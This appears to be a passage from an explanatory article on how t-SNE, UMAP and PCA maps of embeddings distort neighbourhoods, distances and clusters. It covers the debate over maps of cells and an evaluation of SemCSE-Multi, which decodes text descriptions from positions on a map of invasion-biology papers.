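The algorithm then moves the points to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of values:

L = sum of p(i, j) · ln(p(i, j) / q(i, j))

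This objective heavily penalizes placing true neighbours far apart. If a pair has p = 0.1 but the map gives it q = 0.01, its term is 0.1 · ln 10, or about 0.23. The objective only indirectly penalizes placing unrelated items close together. A pair with p = 0.01 and q = 0.1 has a term of about −0.02, but the q values must add up to 1, so its high q leaves less for the true neighbours. Because q falls slowly with distance, moderately similar items can spread out, which relieves some of the crowding on the plane.

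The four equidistant embeddings show how little the objective depends on distance itself. Each of the 12 ordered pairs has p = 1/12. If all four points lie on the same spot of the map, every q is also 1/12, so L is 0, its lowest possible value, even though the map shows no distance between the points.

UMAP (2018) links each embedding to its nearest neighbours in a weighted graph. It then arranges the points on a plane so that a similar graph of their new positions matches the original as closely as possible, as measured by cross-entropy. UMAP is closely related to t-SNE. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) cites work by Böhm and colleagues in which changing one setting of t-SNE produced a range of maps that included UMAP's.

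### Trustworthiness and continuity

A map can add false neighbours or lose true ones. Venna and Kaski (2005), in *Local multidimensional scaling with controlled tradeoff between trustworthiness and continuity*, score the two errors separately. A map is trustworthy if points that are close together on it are also close in the original data, and continuous if points that are close in the original data stay close on the map. They compare trustworthiness to precision, the share of search results that are relevant, and continuity to recall, the share of relevant documents that a search finds.

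Flattening a globe shows why there is a trade-off between continuity and trustworthiness. Cutting it open along the Pacific and flattening it separates Alaska from Siberia, which reduces continuity. Squashing it flat without cutting keeps Alaska next to Siberia but puts places from opposite sides of the Earth on top of each other, which reduces trustworthiness. Venna and Kaski built a mapping method with an adjustable balance between the two. When they set it to favour trustworthiness alone, it split a sphere into roughly two discs.

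For N points and neighbourhoods of size k, their measure of trustworthiness is

1 − 2 / (N · k · (2N − 3k − 1)) · (sum of r(i, j) − k over all false neighbours)

Here r(i, j) is the rank of j among i's neighbours in the original data, so a false neighbour from far away adds a larger penalty than one from just outside the neighbourhood. Continuity uses the same formula with the roles of the map and the original data swapped.

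Suppose a map of ten embeddings shows the correct nearest neighbour for nine of them. For the tenth, it places the farthest embedding (rank 9) nearest and the true nearest neighbour second. With k = 1, the factor in front of the sum is 2/160, or 1/80, so trustworthiness is 1 − 8/80 = 0.90 and continuity is 1 − 1/80, or about 0.99. In Venna and Kaski's experiments, random neighbourhoods scored about 0.5 on both measures, so a score of 0.6 would be poor.

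Venna and Kaski think trustworthiness often matters more, because people notice which points are close together and typically inspect about ten points around the one that interests them. Readers can't see that a neighbour has been lost, but the loss is still an error.

Neither score can be perfect in general. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations* (2025) proves that, for a typical neighbourhood graph, the number of dimensions needed to keep all neighbours close and all other points farther away grows with the logarithm of the number of points. The typical graph is drawn from all possible graphs, most of which have no pattern, so real data may need fewer dimensions.

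### Sizes, gaps and distances on a map

Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, used t-SNE to map artificial data whose structure they knew. When one cluster was ten times as spread out as another, the two appeared about the same size on the map, because t-SNE adapts σᵢ, the width of the Gaussian around each point, to local density.

They also tested three clusters of 50 points, with one pair five times as far apart as another pair. A perplexity of 50 gave a good picture of these distances, but at lower values the clusters looked equally far apart. With 200 points in each cluster, none of the settings they tried showed the distances well. When they mapped 500 random points from a single cloud at a perplexity of 2, the map showed distinct clumps that were not in the data.

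Bergam and colleagues prove that even a perfectly clustered t-SNE map gives little information about how strong the clusters in the data are. Adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the formula for p(j|i) by the same factor, so the probabilities do not change. Suppose distances are 1 within clusters and 3 between them, so the clusters are clearly separate. Adding 1,000 to each squared distance changes the distances to 31.64 and 31.76. The clusters now barely differ, but t-SNE produces the same maps. The researchers used this to build an impostor for a real dataset of 2,638 cells. Its clusters were much weaker than the original's, but its map looked almost the same.

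The impostor did keep the order of each cell's neighbours, which suggests that a map may correctly show that one item is closer than another without showing whether the difference is large. Even the order can be fragile when all the distances are similar, as they often are in high-dimensional data. Bergam and colleagues started from 200 equidistant points, changed the squared distances by no more than 1%, and got very different maps depending on the changes they chose.

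Gaps between clusters can also mislead. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, added a point to a finished t-SNE map and moved its vector gradually from one cluster to another. The point jumped across the gap on the map as its vector went from 47% to 48% of the way. An empty region may therefore be a place where t-SNE would not put any vector, rather than a sign that intermediate vectors are rare.

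*Ptolemy* (2026), which describes a UMAP-based map of data analyses, ranks closeness between points as the most trustworthy information on a map, followed by cluster membership. A long distance suggests that two items are unrelated, but twice the distance doesn't mean they are twice as unrelated. Absolute position has no meaning. The table combines this advice with the other results.

| Feature | On a t-SNE or UMAP map | On a PCA plot |
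|---|---|---|
| Two points close together | Usually similar items, but often not nearest neighbours | Possibly far apart in a direction the plot omits |
| Two points far apart | Probably dissimilar, but by an unknown amount | At least that far apart in the original space |
| A separate cluster | Often a real group, but perhaps a weak one or noise | Separate in the two directions shown |
| A large cluster | Not evidence of more varied items | More varied in the two directions shown |

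Advice of this kind has had limited effect. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed 136 papers on visual analysis, of which 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP. Researchers often used these methods to judge the density of clusters or the distances between them, although PCA is more suitable for both tasks. In about 44% of the papers, researchers gave no reason for their choice of method. Jeon and colleagues also interviewed 12 practitioners, three of whom said they used UMAP because reviewers might criticize an alternative.

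Jeon and colleagues say t-SNE and UMAP are suitable for finding outliers, citing a user study in which people found them best with those two methods. Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE cannot draw one point extremely far from all the others, and in their experiments it often placed distant outliers inside clusters. Both findings could hold for different data, but a t-SNE map without outliers is poor evidence that the data has none.

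### The dispute over maps of cells

Biologists commonly use t-SNE and UMAP to look for cell types. Chari and Pachter tested how much of the original structure survives by comparing each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the original data with its 30 nearest neighbours on the map. The average Jaccard distance between the two sets was consistently above 0.7, on a scale where 0 means the sets are identical and 1 means they have nothing in common. At a distance of 0.7, about 14 of the 30 neighbours would be the same.

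Relations between cell types were also unreliable. When Chari and Pachter ranked the types by their distance from one another, the map's rankings correlated at most 0.4 with the original ones. They also selected groups of equidistant cells, some close together and others far apart. Both kinds looked equally scattered on the map. Within groups of cells, the ratio of the longest distance to the shortest was 4 to 200 times as large on the maps as in the original data. Chari and Pachter conclude that such maps are counterproductive even for exploration.

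They also built a method that arranges cells in the shape of an elephant. The elephant did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, or better, on their two measures, which compare distances between cell types and variation within them.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced this result but argued that it measures the wrong property, because t-SNE and UMAP are not designed to preserve distances. They looked instead at each cell's ten nearest neighbours on the map.

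| | t-SNE and UMAP | PCA and the elephant |
|---|---|---|
| How often neighbours on the map predict the cell's type | Over 90% | Under 62% |
| Share of original neighbours that the map keeps | 15% to 40% | Under 5% |

A cell's neighbours on a t-SNE map are therefore mostly cells of the same type, but not the ones closest to it in the original data. Text descriptions of activations similarly often get the subject right and the details wrong. The cell types in this test came from earlier clustering of the same data, which could favour maps that emphasize clusters, but Lause and colleagues got the same result on simulated data with known types.

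Part of the disagreement is about what a map should preserve. The clusters on the t-SNE and UMAP maps were more distinct than in the original data. Lause and colleagues take this as a sign that distances between thousands of noisy measurements are not worth preserving. The proof by Bergam and colleagues suggests the less favourable reading that t-SNE can make weak clusters look strong. The simulated data shows that clusters on a map can be real, but a reader cannot use it to tell whether a particular cluster is real.

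The two sides disagree less about practical use. Both reject measurements taken from the map, and Lause and colleagues want researchers to check anything they find on a map against the original data. De Bodt and colleagues, who include Kobak and UMAP's first author, Leland McInnes, likewise recommend using maps to suggest hypotheses. In their own work, maps revealed clusters of retracted papers that nobody had been looking for. Anthropic gives natural language autoencoders much the same role, using their descriptions to suggest what an auditor should investigate.

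### Separate embeddings for separate aspects

A map of scientific papers shows which ones have similar embeddings, but not why. Two papers might be neighbours because they test the same theory or because they study the same animal. *SemCSE-Multi* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) addresses this by giving each paper several embeddings, one for each aspect, and decoding them into text. The work focuses mainly on invasion biology, the study of species that spread into new ecosystems.

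They chose six aspects: hypothesis, ecosystem, research question, species, methodology and recommendation. For each of 37,786 abstracts, the language model Mistral Small 3.1 wrote four one-sentence summaries of each aspect, or answered that the aspect did not apply. The instructions excluded names of species and places so the embeddings would capture general traits. For example, a summary might mention a small omnivorous rodent instead of a black rat.

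Brinner and Zarrieß then trained an encoder for each aspect to produce similar 150-dimensional vectors for two summaries of the same abstract and dissimilar vectors for summaries of different abstracts. They also trained a single model to predict all six embeddings from the abstract, so that new papers do not need summaries.

The embeddings seem to separate the aspects. On 954 test abstracts with hypotheses labelled by people, similarity between hypothesis embeddings had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the labels. The best of five existing models reached 0.23, and SemCSE-Multi's own species embeddings reached 0.15. Recommendations were an exception. Few abstracts make any, and Mistral sometimes wrote summaries of recommendations that the abstract did not support.

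The decoder is a frozen language model with a small trained adapter, like those that feed film embeddings to a language model. The adapter turns an aspect embedding into five vectors, which the language model receives in place of words, and adds five more that are the same for every embedding. It is trained so that the language model reproduces Mistral's summaries. Brinner and Zarrieß tested two language models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral Small 3.1.

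One example is a paper about invasive rats that displace each other on islands. From the species embedding, the decoder correctly described small, omnivorous rodents that reproduce quickly. From the research-question embedding, it described competition between two invaders but attributed "an allelopathic effect" to one of them. Allelopathy is the release, mostly by plants, of chemicals that affect other organisms, and the abstract does not mention it. The decoded recommendation included a warning about hybridization that is not in the abstract either. The decoder made these errors on the original embeddings, before any map was involved.

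### Recovering a vector from a point on the map

To draw a map, Brinner and Zarrieß apply t-SNE to the embeddings of one aspect, or to a weighted mixture of several. A user can then click on any position, and the system looks for an embedding that would belong there:

1. It keeps all existing embeddings and map positions fixed and adds the chosen position to the map.
2. It starts with the average embedding of the five papers nearest to that position.
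3. It adjusts this vector to minimize the t-SNE objective L. Ordinary t-SNE moves points on the map to match the embeddings, whereas here the point stays still and the embedding moves.
4. It passes the result to the decoder.

The search covers only the first 20 principal components of the embedding space. Without some restriction, the two coordinates of a map point would have to determine 150 numbers. The restriction keeps the recovered vector within the main directions in which real papers differ, but it also excludes anything unusual about a paper that lies outside those directions.

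The test leaves out one paper at a time. The system makes a map of the other papers, finds where the left-out paper belongs on it and deletes that paper's embedding. It then recovers an embedding from the position alone. Brinner and Zarrieß measure how well the decoder predicts the left-out paper's summaries from this recovered embedding.

### Perplexity with the right and the wrong embedding

For text, perplexity is the exponential of the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the decoder gives to each correct token. If a three-token summary gets probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, which means the decoder is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect prediction scores 1. The perplexity setting in t-SNE applies the same idea to neighbours instead of tokens.

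These results are for the Llama decoder. The first five rows concern invasion biology, and the last two come from a smaller experiment with 15,000 medical abstracts.

| Aspect | True embedding | Recovered from the map | Another paper's embedding | No embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis, in general terms | 5.86 | 8.16 | 22.52 | 53.88 |
| Research question | 5.76 | 8.67 | 21.80 | 27.18 |
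| Species | 5.00 | 5.94 | 13.94 | 37.87 |
| Methodology | 5.37 | 6.67 | 16.37 | 94.08 |
| Recommendation | 13.14 | 17.82 | 27.14 | 65.50 |
| Disease | 6.28 | 11.76 | 25.20 | 30.08 |
| Patient group | 7.39 | 11.02 | 39.44 | 111.86 |

The score of 53.88 without an embedding is a weak baseline. Using another paper's embedding lowers it to 22.52, presumably because any hypothesis embedding shifts the decoder toward sentences about invasive species in Mistral's style. This shuffled baseline is therefore the fairer comparison, and the further drop to 5.86 with the paper's own embedding is good evidence that the decoder uses information specific to that embedding.

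The map position preserves much of this information. On a logarithmic scale, the recovered vector keeps about 75% of the true embedding's advantage over the shuffled baseline for general hypotheses, 83% for species, and only 55% for diseases. The figure for general hypotheses is ln(22.52/8.16) / ln(22.52/5.86). These percentages are rough because they use averages over many papers.

Brinner and Zarrieß did not compare the recovered vector with its starting point, the average of the five nearest papers. That average might do almost as well, because a paper's neighbours on the map tend to have similar summaries. If so, the result would confirm that the map groups similar papers, but searching for a vector would add little. It would then be simpler to show the user the summaries of the nearest papers, where every statement would at least refer to a known paper.

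Perplexity measures how much probability the decoder assigns to a summary generated by Mistral, so it also does not measure whether the decoder's own text is true. If Mistral's summary misstates an abstract, a decoder that predicts the same mistake gets a better score. And a decoder can assign a high probability to the right summary while generating something else, such as the remark about allelopathy. Brinner and Zarrieß did not have people check how many of the decoded claims were true of the papers.

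### Regions where no paper belongs

Brinner and Zarrieß tested their method only at positions where t-SNE had placed a real paper, so their results don't fully support their conclusion that it gives accurate descriptions of arbitrary positions on the map. Most of the tested positions were probably in or near clusters of papers on related subjects. A user is more likely to be curious about a large gap, since it might suggest research that nobody has done.

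A gap in the map has no left-out paper to compare the text with. If Liu and colleagues' jumping point is typical, there may also be no embedding that t-SNE would place there. The search would still return the vector with the lowest L, and the decoder would produce a fluent sentence from it. Information about ecology already in the language model could make that sentence plausible even if the position had no meaning.

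Conversely, many different vectors can share one position, as the two in the PCA example do. The search returns only one of them, and which one it returns may depend on where it started. The decoded text then describes one possible paper, but a user could easily mistake it for a description of the whole region.

Placing a vector on a map is not evidence that it resembles the data there. When Chari and Pachter used UMAP to add random, evenly spread points to an existing map of cells, the points took on a structure similar to the cells'. Confirming that a recovered vector maps back to the chosen position is therefore only a minimal check.

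Repeating the search from several starting vectors would be a better test. If the decoded descriptions agree, the map position at least constrains the text. If one describes rodents on islands and another describes weeds in rivers, the position does not determine what a paper there would be about.
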